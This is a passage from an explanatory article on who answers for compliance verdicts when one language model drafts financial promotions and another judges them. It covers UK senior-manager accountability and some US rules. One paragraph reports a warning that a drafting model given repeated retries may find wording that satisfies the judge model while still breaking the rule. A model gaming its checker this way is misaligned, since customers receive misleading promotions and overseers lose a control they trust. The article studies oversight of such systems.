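# Who answers for an automated compliance verdict when AI judges check AI output

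## How one AI comes to certify another, and what it means to answer for the result

A compliance verdict is a finding on whether a document or decision meets the rules that govern it. At banks, insurers and investment firms, someone in the compliance department has traditionally read the advertisement, loan decision or customer letter and either cleared it or sent it back. Large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, can now do both the writing and the checking. One model (the drafting model) writes the text, and a second (the judge model) checks it against the rules and returns a verdict that it complies, that it does not comply, or that it must go to a person. If a text that passes then goes straight out, the firm has published something no person has read.

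Financial law holds firms liable, and in several countries it also holds named senior people accountable for the part of the business they run. Regulators can't fine a model or bar it from the industry, so when a judge model passes a text that breaks a rule, a person may have to answer for the model's verdict. Who that person is and what they must answer for depend on how the firm set up its chain of AI checks and what its regulator requires.

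### An investment firm with 10,000 promotions a month

A hypothetical UK investment firm sells funds to the public and publishes 10,000 retail promotions a month. These are emails, app notifications and social media posts, many of them variants of one message for different groups of customers. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 1,670 hours, the work of ten or eleven full-time reviewers. The firm uses two models instead, and each promotion passes through five steps.

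1. A marketing employee writes a prompt: announce the new bond fund to customers who hold a lot of cash, 80 words, friendly tone. The employee attaches the facts about the fund.
2. The drafting model writes the promotion.
3. Software picks out of the firm's rulebook the rules that bear on this kind of promotion, such as those on risk warnings, fees and claims about past performance. These form the checklist.
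4. The judge model reads the draft against the checklist and returns a verdict with reasons.
5. A draft that complies goes out automatically. A draft that does not comply goes back to the drafting model, with the reasons attached, for another try. Doubtful drafts go to a compliance officer.

The oversight chain consists of two models and five parties, none of whom reads a routine promotion on an ordinary day. The business owner is the head of retail marketing, who wants the promotions out. The compliance officer writes the rulebook and handles the doubtful cases. The model's owner runs the judge model day to day, writes its instructions and chooses its version. A validator, who did not build the judge model and gains nothing from its approval, tests it before the firm relies on it. The supplier is the outside company that provides the underlying language model.

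The second half of the chain exists as a prototype, which Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026) built and tested at the US bank Capital One and describe in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*. Their software turns the draft and each of 460 requirements into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then keeps the 50 requirements most similar to the draft. A small language model checks the draft against one requirement at a time, writes out its reasoning, and ends with "True" if the draft violates the requirement or "False" if it does not. In the paper's example, the draft advertises a checking account with no monthly fee for the first six months, and the requirement is that marketing disclose any waived fee and the date it takes effect. The draft gives the length of the waiver but neither an amount nor a date, so the answer should be "True" unless the small print supplies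 them.

Keeping only 50 requirements spares the system 89% of the comparisons, but it also leaves out some requirements that matter. The top 50 contained on average 89% of the requirements relevant to a draft, and a test draft had about ten, so roughly one per draft never reached the judging model. A verdict of "complies" from such a system means only that the draft broke none of the rules the software selected. A larger language model produced the answer key for training and testing, which adds a third AI to the chain.

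### How a language model acts as a judge

A judge model is usually an ordinary language model with particular instructions. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the arrangement in one line:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the item under evaluation, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps examples), $\oplus$ joins the two into one input, $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model's probability distribution over possible continuations, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation. The firm pastes the draft together with the rules and reads the model's continuation as a verdict. That verdict depends on $C$ as well as on the draft, and Gu and colleagues warn that minor changes to the wording of $C$ can make results unstable, so whoever writes the instructions partly determines the verdict. The model also samples from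 a distribution, so the same draft can get different verdicts on different days unless the owner turns the randomness down.

The criteria in $C$ take the form of a rubric, a written description of what earns which mark. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which assigns the model the role of a fair judge, supplies the rubric, and requires written feedback followed by a whole-number mark from 0 to 4. Other designs avoid overall marks. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, the judge model checks each small criterion separately and reports only whether the answer meets it; a separate calculation produces the score. This second design is attractive for compliance work because an officer can see which item failed.

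Some rules can't be broken into items, though. UK rules require promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, points out that a promotion can carry every required disclaimer and still mislead as a whole. Sarkar therefore has the assessor produce a probability of compliance, $s$, and sends the case to a person if $s$ is below an escalation threshold, $\tau$. The invented firm would also need a second, lower threshold, and drafts scoring below it would go straight back for rewriting.

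Few choices in the chain matter more than where the firm sets its two thresholds. If the scores are calibrated, nine in ten drafts with a score $s$ of 0.9 comply, and the expected number of false passes (verdicts of "complies" on drafts that break a rule) is the sum of $1 - s$ over everything the firm publishes. If 9,000 of the month's drafts clear the upper threshold with an average score of 0.97, the firm should expect 9,000 × 0.03 = 270 rule-breaking promotions a month. Raising the upper threshold lowers that number but gives the compliance officer more to read. Raising the lower threshold produces more false alarms (verdicts of "does not comply" on drafts that break no rule). Someone at the firm sets both thresholds once, and so accepts an error rate for thousands of promotions not yet written. Uncalibrated scores are worse because nobody knows what error rate the firm has accepted.

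A firm can also use several judge models and look at where they disagree. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, who validate AI systems for financial institutions, recommend rubrics with explicit thresholds, calibrated against examples that people have reviewed. They also recommend sending cases with high disagreement to an expert instead of averaging the scores. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) similarly treats disagreement as a sign that compliance with a particular rule is uncertain. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Payzun and colleagues note, judges can share blind spots. They also warn that systems can learn to satisfy the judge. This is a risk in step 5 above, where a drafting model gets its failed drafts back with reasons, as many times as it needs, and may end up with wording that passes the judge model but still breaks the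 rule.

### Cause, liability, accountability and blame

Suppose one of the firm's promotions offers "steady income" from the bond fund and leaves out that investors can lose money. The judge model passes it, and 40,000 customers receive it. People who ask "who is responsible?" may mean any of four things.

Someone who asks who answers for the breach may want to know what caused it. The marketing employee asked for 80 words, the drafting model dropped the warning to fit, the selection software left the risk-warning rule off the checklist, and the supplier had changed the judge's underlying model two days earlier. If any one of these had not happened, the promotion might never have gone out. In this sense, models and software can be causes as well as people.

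Liability is a legal matter between the firm and its regulator or customers, and the firm is liable because it published the promotion. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports unresolved friction between financial firms and their vendors over accountability, but restates the established standard that the firms are liable. The investment firm may have a contract claim against its supplier, but it remains liable to its customers.

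In the sense that matters most here, accountability belongs to an individual, whom the regulator can require to explain what happened in an area of the business and can sanction if the explanation falls short. It comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong. With AI, that role is often hard to identify because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard observes, many people may help approve, roll out and maintain a tool.

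Blame is a judgement that somebody behaved badly. A head of marketing who had the judge model tested, watched its results and acted on warnings may be fully accountable for the bond promotion without being to blame for it. The test in UK law is whether such a person took reasonable steps. A junior analyst who noticed the missing warning and kept quiet is to blame, but may not hold a role in which a regulator would ask them to explain the firm's controls.

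Many bad arguments about AI and responsibility confuse causing a result, being accountable for it, and having done wrong. People say "the model did it" as though identifying the cause settled who is accountable. Just as often, they infer that someone who is accountable did wrong, which makes sensible managers reluctant to put their names to anything.

### Why finance made accountability personal

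Firm liability was the main tool for holding banks to account before the 2008 financial crisis, and it left senior bankers largely untouched. In 2012, after it emerged that traders at several banks had rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, the UK Parliament set up a commission on banking standards. The first theme of its report, *Changing banking for good* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013), was making individual responsibility a reality, above all at the top. The commission's chairman complained that senior figures sheltered behind an "accountability firewall" (UK Parliament, *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, wrote in its response that the commission had found individuals claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions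 when things went wrong (FCA, 2013).

The remedy was to give named people defined responsibilities in advance. In its response to the Commission, the Bank of England accepted that large firms must delegate tasks but held that this must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior people. It adopted the Commission's principle that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". The resulting rules, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, came into force in 2016. According to the Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), lawmakers wrote the detail into statute because confidence in regulatory oversight was low after the crisis.

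Nobody in 2013 had judge models in mind, but an oversight chain made of models supplies both of the old excuses, ignorance and collective decision-making. The claim of ignorance is now literally true because nobody read the promotion, and the decision is collective because it involves five parties and two models. There are already signs that responsibility is being diffused. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) summarises the regulators' 2024 survey of AI in finance, in which 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, yet most firms reported three or more accountable persons or bodies. That could be a sensible division of labour or the diffusion the Commission warned about, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

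Firms commonly divide the work into three lines. The business takes the risks and runs the everyday controls. Compliance and risk staff set standards and challenge the business. Internal audit checks both and reports to the board. In the invented firm, the head of marketing sits in the first line and the compliance officer and validator in the second. The judge model fits badly into this scheme because it does second-line work at the speed of an everyday control. If marketing owns it, a pass amounts to marketing approving its own copy, and compliance still has to check the model. If compliance owns it, compliance becomes part of the production process, and somebody else has to challenge its work.

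### How far firms have gone

The best figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions). Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

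Most of these agents have limited autonomy. Of the 105 firms, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2%, or about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents. About 16% used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned use. No more than 9% expected to use them within a year for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

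A June 2026 survey report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, gives a very different impression. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The results probably differ mostly because the surveys use the word "autonomy" differently. An agent that acts within predefined rules is autonomous on a loose definition but falls well short of broad autonomy in the Bank's categories.

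In the Bank's survey, 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The model's owner at the invented firm may therefore be unable to say what changed when the supplier updates the model underlying the judge.

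The survey has limits as evidence. Participation was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and firms described themselves. The regulators caution against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and the scope changed. Percentages of firms are also a poor guide to the number of AI systems, because ten firms accounted for 43% of all those reported, according to Wraight. Responses closed on 31 July, and practice was changing during the year. In February, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank that human review was breaking down as volume increased. In July, the FCA's *The Mills Review* described firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

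Neither DIGIT nor Wraight reports a question or a figure on one model checking another, the arrangement that matters most here, so the survey coverage does not show how common it is. The published categories would not identify it either. The invented firm could truthfully report an agent that acts within predefined rules and an agent for customer communications, and might well answer "no" to a question about approving customer outcomes, while a judge model cleared 9,000 promotions a month.

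## Naming the person who answers under the UK Senior Managers Regime

Under the UK Senior Managers Regime, a firm must establish in advance who answers for a compliance verdict. It divides its business into areas, names a senior manager for each, and tells the regulator who they are. Each manager is responsible for their area, whatever tools people use in it. If a firm replaces its human reviewers with a judge model, the same managers therefore remain accountable unless the firm rewrites their responsibilities. The regime is much less clear about what those managers must do to check the model.

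### From a job to a legal responsibility

The process starts with a list of senior management functions (SMFs), jobs that nobody may normally hold without a regulator's approval. The list belongs to the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The chief executive holds SMF1, the chief risk officer SMF4, the head of compliance SMF16, and the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology, SMF24. SMF18 applies to whoever runs a part of the business that no other function holder covers. The FCA said in its policy statement PS26/6, *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), that it expects an SMF18 holder to be the most senior individual reporting into the governing body.

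Most investment firms are "core" firms and need to fill only a few of these functions. The largest are "enhanced" firms, which must fill more of them and give a senior manager overall responsibility for each activity. In this example, the invented firm is enhanced, and its head of retail marketing reports directly to the board and holds SMF18. At many firms, the head of retail marketing would report to an executive, who would hold the function instead.

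When a firm applies for approval of a senior manager, it sends the regulator a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person manages. An enhanced firm also keeps a management responsibilities map, which shows how these statements fit together and who reports to whom. The regulators list certain "prescribed" responsibilities, and the firm must give each one to a named senior manager. According to PS26/6, the most important consideration in choosing that manager is whether they are the most senior person responsible for managing the area.

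The regulator's copies of these documents can be out of date. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to notify the regulator of a change, and if they make several changes in that period, they need to send only the latest version. The invented firm could move responsibility for the judge model from marketing to compliance in May and back again in September, and the FCA might never receive the version in between. The firm must still keep every version, and for a breach in July, its own copy of that version would be the best evidence of who was responsible for the model.

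The last layer is the conduct rules, which require nearly all staff to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Where the Consumer Duty (the FCA's standard for retail business) applies, they must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Senior managers have four more rules. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively, to make sure it complies with regulatory requirements, and to delegate only to appropriate people whom they then oversee. They must also disclose information that the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. A person breaks a conduct rule only if they are personally culpable, which Addleshaw Goddard explains depends on whether their conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard.

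### The duty of responsibility and who must prove it

A breach of a conduct rule is the individual's own breach. The duty of responsibility, in section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, starts from a breach by the firm and works back to a person. The FCA must show four things:

1. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
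3. The person was then responsible for managing any of the activities in relation to which the firm broke it.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach occurring or continuing.

Section 66B gives the PRA the same power. A regulator that proves all four can fine the manager, censure them publicly, or restrict what they do in the industry.

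The FCA would have little trouble proving the first two elements for the promotion that offered "steady income" from a bond fund and left out the risk of loss, since approvals are on a public register and the promotion was misleading. For the third, under its guidance, the FCA looks beyond the statement of responsibilities to evidence of how the firm worked in practice, including minutes, emails and organisation charts. Out-of-date paperwork therefore wouldn't protect a manager who in fact ran the judge model. The dispute would be over the fourth element.

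Parliament originally put the burden of proof for that fourth element on the manager. Under the Banking Reform Act of 2013, once the FCA had proved the first three, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the FCA that they had taken reasonable steps. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had recommended this reversal because regulators had found it so hard to pin failures on individuals. The Treasury dropped it in October 2015, a few months before the regime began, because it was about to extend the regime from banks to the whole industry and thought a reversed burden disproportionate for so many firms. Critics had also argued that the reversal undermined the presumption of innocence. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, said that dropping it changed the process but not the substance.

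With a judge model, the difference could be substantial when records are poor. Suppose the firm kept no log of which rules the selection software put on the checklist for the bond promotion. Under the abandoned version, the head of marketing would have had no way to show that the control worked. Under current law, the missing log instead makes the FCA's case harder to prove. The manager is still at risk, though, because the FCA can argue that anyone competent in the job would have made sure that a log existed.

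### What counts as reasonable steps

The FCA judges a senior manager against what a competent one would have done at the time in that specific position, and its guidance rules out hindsight. The guidance, in the FCA's manual on decisions and penalties, also lists factors, and the main ones appear below beside the facts that would be relevant to them after the bond promotion.

| What the FCA considers | Facts that would matter at the invented firm |
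|---|---|
| The manager's role, and the size and complexity of the business | 10,000 promotions a month, two models and an outside supplier |
| What the manager knew or ought to have known, including from the handover when they took the job | The validator's error figures, and whether anyone reported the supplier's update two days earlier |
| The expertise the manager had or should have had | Enough to know what an average score of 0.97 implies, though not enough to build the model |
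| The steps the manager took, and the other steps open to them | The threshold for automatic publication, and any regular reading of promotions that passed |
| Whether reporting lines, procedures and monitoring worked | Who hears about a rise in false passes, and how soon |
| How the manager responded to a suspected breach | The time between the first complaint and a halt to automatic publication |
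| Whether any delegation was reasonable and properly overseen | The competence of the model's owner, and what that person reported upwards |

A chain of models changes the fourth row most. When people read every promotion, a manager could only guess where the next mistake would be. If a judge model gives each draft a calibrated score, the manager can estimate how many violations extra human review could catch. The invented firm publishes 9,000 promotions a month on the judge's verdict alone and should expect 270 of them to break a rule. If the 500 with the lowest scores average 0.80, they should contain about 100 of the 270. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, or about half of one reviewer's month. A head of marketing who knew this and wouldn't pay for half a reviewer would find it hard to argue that nothing more could reasonably be done. One who never asked for the figures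 would have much the same difficulty, because the FCA also considers what a manager ought to have known.

Addleshaw Goddard considers a case more favourable to the manager. A senior manager approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, having been advised that the technology will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can yet fix this. The manager's firm puts imperfect safeguards in place. The average time to reach a customer outcome falls from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% of cases the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable but calls the matter arguable under the present rules.

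That answer seems right, but much depends on whether anyone could have told in advance which cases belonged to the 5%. The example leaves this open. If the failures were random, the manager could only choose whether to use the tool at all, and a large benefit to most customers is a good reason to use it. If the failures clustered among low scores or one type of customer, the manager could have kept the benefit and sent those cases to a person. It would also help to know how often the previous human process failed. That comparison may be the manager's best defence, but it isn't available if the firm never measured its reviewers' error rate before replacing them.

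### Delegating to a person and relying on a model

Senior managers can't read 10,000 promotions, so the regime lets them delegate tasks, though they remain responsible for them. Under the third rule for senior managers, they must take reasonable steps to ensure that they delegate to an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. Under FCA guidance, a manager should have reasonable grounds to believe the delegate has the competence, knowledge, seniority and skill for the task, and should not accept implausible explanations from subordinates without testing them.

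This rule was written for delegation to people. A judge model has no seniority, and the firm can't discipline it or ask it to account for last month's work. The more natural reading is that the senior manager delegates to the model's owner, who uses the model as a control. On that reading, it must be shown both that the owner is competent and properly supervised, which falls under the delegation rule, and that the control works, which falls under the rules on effective control and compliance. A manager who hires an excellent engineer and receives a monthly report on running costs and downtime, but never sees an estimate of false passes, might satisfy the first requirement and miss the second.

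The guidance about explanations is still useful here, because the judge model writes a reason beside each verdict, and these reasons tend to be fluent whether or not the verdict is right. A manager who samples the reasons and finds them sensible still can't tell whether the verdicts are correct. To check that, the manager needs someone to compare the verdicts with an independent reading of the same promotions.

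### When two managers point at each other

The head of retail marketing answers for the draft because marketing asked for it, supplied the facts, and runs the promotion of funds to the public, where the breach occurred.

Who answers for the verdict depends on what the firm has written down. If the compliance department cleared promotions before the models arrived, the head of compliance still answers for clearance, because replacing the reviewers with software does not move the responsibility. Others share the responsibility. Addleshaw Goddard expects that many firms will look first to the chief operations officer, who is normally responsible for technology, and notes that the chief risk officer normally manages the overall risk control framework. At the invented firm, the chief operations officer would answer for the software and the supplier's contract, and the chief risk officer for how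 the firm validates models.

After the bond promotion, the head of marketing tells the FCA that compliance cleared it. The head of compliance replies that her team only wrote the rulebook and that marketing's system published the text without anyone's approval. The FCA can pursue both and examine what each did, because section 66A applies to a manager who was responsible for any of the activities the firm's breach related to. Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that one senior manager could escape liability by pointing to colleagues responsible for IT systems and risk management.

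Relying on a colleague can still be a reasonable step. If the statements of responsibilities assigned clearance to compliance, and the head of marketing read the monthly error figures and reported anything odd, he has a good defence and attention shifts to how the head of compliance tested the model. If neither statement mentions automated clearance, both managers have a problem, since each should have noticed that nobody was responsible for it. The chief executive may have one too, for letting the firm run an activity without a clear owner.

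The regulator faces a harder case when everybody did their own part well enough. The selection software left the risk-warning rule off the checklist. Marketing believed that compliance had tested the selection step, compliance believed that operations had, and operations believed that the validator covered it. Each belief might be reasonable, and the FCA would have to prove otherwise for each manager separately. The Commission complained of this kind of diffusion of responsibility in 2013. One sentence in one manager's statement can prevent it by making that person responsible for the accuracy of automated clearance, including the selection of rules.

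### Why no senior manager holds an AI function

In October 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked in discussion paper DP5/22, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, whether firms should have a dedicated senior management function or a prescribed responsibility for AI. They observed that the chief operations and chief risk functions already covered much of this responsibility. According to the regulators' feedback statement a year later, most respondents thought existing governance structures were sufficient. Because firms used AI in many departments for unrelated purposes, respondents doubted that one person could sensibly answer for all of it. Several wanted more guidance on reasonable steps instead. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA and PRA maintained their position in evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

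There is a good argument for the regulators' decision to keep responsibility with the business area. A chief AI officer at the firm in this example would know how the judge model works but not whether "steady income" fairly describes a bond fund, and the head of marketing could blame that officer for mistakes. Under the current approach, the person who benefits from publishing promotions quickly also answers for any errors in them. The drawback is that firms don't have to name the person who decides that the judge model is good enough to use. That decision affects every promotion in the month, and at a badly organised firm it may be left to whoever configured the software.

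The closest thing to such a rule covers algorithmic trading, in which software decides when and how to place orders. Section 27.8 of SYSC, the FCA's rulebook on senior management and systems, lists jobs below senior manager level that can cause significant harm. The firm itself must certify, at least once a year, that each person in such a job is fit and proper to do it. The algorithmic trading job covers people who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm or of a material change to one, and people with significant responsibility for monitoring whether an algorithm still complies with the firm's obligations.

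Nobody approves each order that a trading algorithm sends, so the FCA attached the personal check to the act of approving the system. This approach fits a judge model well, because nobody reads each promotion either. If the invented firm did the same, it would certify the person who approves the judge model for use and the person who monitors its error rate. Neither would carry the duty of responsibility, which applies only to senior managers, but both would be identifiable individuals whose competence the firm had formally assessed.

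The comparison with algorithmic trading is weaker in two ways. A faulty trading algorithm often shows up quickly in losses or rejected orders, while a misleading promotion may produce no complaint until the fund falls in value. A trading firm also usually knows when it has changed its algorithm. The invented firm rents its judge from a supplier that can update the underlying model without the firm's approval, so a rule about "material changes" would work only if the contract required the supplier to give notice.

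### What Parliament and the FCA said in 2026

The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises financial policy, addressed the uncertainty about reasonable steps in a report of 20 January 2026. It concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on the consumer protection rules and the level of assurance expected of senior managers for harm caused through AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. It also appears to have heard that worry about personal liability was holding back adoption in some areas.

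"Assurance" here means evidence that a system works well enough to rely on, and a level of assurance would set how much of that evidence a manager should obtain. For the invented firm, it might determine whether testing the judge on 500 promotions is enough or 5,000 are needed, and whether somebody must repeat the test after each update.

The FCA's largest contribution was *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published on 6 July 2026. In it, Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, examined how AI could change retail finance by 2030, drawing on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and 140 written submissions. He arranged uses of AI along a spectrum of five human roles. These include the operator, who uses AI as a tool; the collaborator, who plans and acts with it; the approver, who authorises actions it has prepared; and the observer, who monitors it while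 it acts within agreed limits.

The summaries are less clear about the middle role, consultant. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* describes AI that recommends while the human decides. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) describes AI that leads while the human gives guidance. The difference matters because Mills found the Senior Managers Regime robust up to and including the consultant role, and strained beyond it. A person still makes each decision in that role under the first description, but may not under the second.

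The invented firm is past that point on either description. Its staff are observers for the 9,000 promotions that go out automatically, and its compliance officer is an approver for the doubtful ones, authorising text that a model wrote.

Mills's concern about these last two roles was that opaque systems and model drift (a gradual change in how a model performs) could open a gap between what AI does and anyone the regulator can hold to account. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* quotes his phrase for the missing person, a "de facto responsible party". Kirk and colleagues add that managers could also find it harder to show reasonable steps and "meaningful human control". This second difficulty looks more serious. A firm with careful statements of responsibilities can always name someone, and the Review's position is that individuals remain accountable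 for outcomes even where they don't directly control a model's behaviour. But the firm may be unable to show that the named person could have known the model was going wrong.

Kirk and colleagues report that no respondent argued for changing the accountability model. Mills recommended no new senior management functions, but he suggested clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing AI before and after deployment. In Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), the lawyer Matt Gregory reads Mills as expecting operational resilience and the boundary between regulated and unregulated services to come under strain sooner than the accountability model.

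Law firms advise managers that having a person "in the loop" will not satisfy the regime by itself (TLT; Kirk and colleagues). TLT advises firms to write down that person's task, the information they receive, the points at which they can step in, and the procedures for logging and escalating a challenge. The invented firm could write all of this down for the doubtful cases that go to its compliance officer, but for the other 9,000 promotions it would first have to decide who the person is.

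In October the FCA published examples of good practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) criticised the examples for shedding little light on what the regulator expects. On 24 November the FCA issued *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a statement for firms and technology companies that plan to offer AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and what controls they need in real time and under stress.

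The invented firm's head of marketing can't use the supplier's change to the model as an excuse, because the FCA expects the firm to understand what it bought. This may be hard, since Addleshaw Goddard warns that detailed due diligence on a proprietary tool is sometimes unrealistic. The statement is less helpful with the Committee's request, because a manager who accepts it may still not know how many test cases are enough or what rate of false passes the FCA would tolerate.

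### How the wider reform affects AI oversight

While Parliament and the FCA were discussing AI, they were also making the regime lighter. The Treasury consulted in July 2025 and received 58 responses. In April 2026 it published its decisions in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, and the FCA published PS26/6, the first phase of changes that need no new law. Most of these changes took effect on 24 April and the rest of the main package on 10 July. Besides letting firms update statements more slowly, the FCA raised some of the financial thresholds for enhanced status by 30%. A firm that drops below a threshold may no longer need a responsibilities map, the document most likely to show that nobody is responsible for the judge model.

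PS26/6 also gives firms more time when a senior manager leaves or is away unexpectedly. Previously, a stand-in could do the job for 12 weeks while the firm obtained approval for someone. Now the firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the candidate can carry on until the regulator decides. The conduct rules for senior managers apply to the stand-in during this period. If the head of compliance resigned, someone the FCA had not yet assessed could therefore be responsible for the judge model for several months, which makes a written handover of the model's known faults more important.

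The second phase goes further and depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which had not become law when the regulators opened their consultations on 22 October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) sets out the main proposals. The regulators would end the Certification Regime, under which firms vouch each year for staff below senior manager level. They would also let larger firms fill some senior management functions by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The FCA estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they spend complying with the regime. Replies are due by 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to introduce the changes in the second half of 2027.

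Managers whom firms only notify to the regulator, without seeking approval, would still owe the same duty of responsibility as approved managers, and firms would still have to check that relevant staff are competent. Critics worry more about who gets appointed. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that notification could let unsuitable people through, and the FCA accepts that it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Supporters, including Salem and Borley (2026) in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, see the Bill as a chance to make the regulator work faster. There isn't much delay left to remove from approvals, though. By the FCA's own figures, it already decides 94.7% of senior manager applications within the two-month limit that the government proposes.

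For AI oversight, the larger loss may be the requirement to certify people who approve trading algorithms. It rests on the part of the Act that the Treasury plans to repeal, so it would end too unless the FCA writes a replacement. Firms would then have no formal duty to certify anyone who approves an automated system, in trading or elsewhere, and their senior manager would have to judge alone whether they were fit for the job.

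## Naming the person who answers in the United States, Asia, Australia and Ireland

The United States has no general equivalent of the UK Senior Managers Regime. American rules for brokers hold the person a firm appoints to supervise the work responsible, and require the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has compliance processes. New York also requires banks to certify their transaction-monitoring programmes, which comes closer than anything in the UK rules to requiring someone to sign off on a judge model. Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia and Ireland follow the British approach of naming senior managers for defined areas, but the consequences a named manager can face differ considerably between them.

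### The designated supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit body that regulates US brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. FINRA's basic rule on responsibility, *3110. Supervision* (Rule 3110), requires a firm to have a system for supervising its staff that is "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm keeps final responsibility, but for each type of business it must designate a registered principal (a manager qualified and registered with FINRA) with authority to supervise that business. It must also assign every registered employee to a named supervisor and keep records of the supervisors' names and dates of service for at least three years.

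If the invented investment firm opened an American brokerage and used the same two models there, it would be subject to FINRA's Rule 2210, which requires a registered principal to approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. A retail communication is one that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, so the rule would cover most of the 10,000 promotions. Sending out 9,000 of them on the judge model's verdict alone would break the rule, even if they were all fair. The rule could change, because FINRA is modernising its communications rules and expects to file a proposal with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027.

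Messages to smaller groups count as correspondence, and firms have more freedom to decide, according to risk, how much of it to review. Where Rule 3110 requires a review, a registered principal must conduct it, and the record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on significant problems. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The principal may delegate parts of the review to unregistered people but remains ultimately responsible for it.

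FINRA wrote this delegation rule with junior staff in mind. A judge model can't register as a principal, and it probably isn't one of the "persons" to whom a principal may delegate. It is safer to treat the model as a tool and the principal as the reviewer, even though the principal may never have seen the message. A firm that recorded the model as the reviewer would have an accurate log, but might not have the evidence the rule requires.

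Rule 3110 also generally bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, and from reporting to, or having their pay set by, anyone they supervise. If the person who runs the judge model counts as a supervisor of marketing's output, the head of marketing can't be that person's boss. The UK regime lets the firm decide who that person reports to.

In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), FINRA addressed a case close to that of a judge model. It told firms that use generative AI in their supervisory systems, such as to review electronic correspondence, to have policies on model risk management, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. The same rules apply to tools a firm buys. But FINRA created no new requirements in the notice and did not discuss what changes when a model also wrote the correspondence.

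FINRA held a roundtable on AI in September 2026, and its October agenda lists draft guidance on AI tools for the fourth quarter "and following". The supervision changes its board approved in June concern inspections and office locations (FINRA, 2026). Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that, for AI agents, FINRA suggests narrow system access, detailed logs and clear authority to shut them down.

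### Failure to supervise, and the defence

The SEC's power over supervisors comes from section 15(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It can sanction someone who failed reasonably to supervise another person, if that other person was subject to their supervision and broke the securities laws. A similar provision covers investment advisers. Congress wrote a defence into both, and a supervisor has not failed if two things are true:

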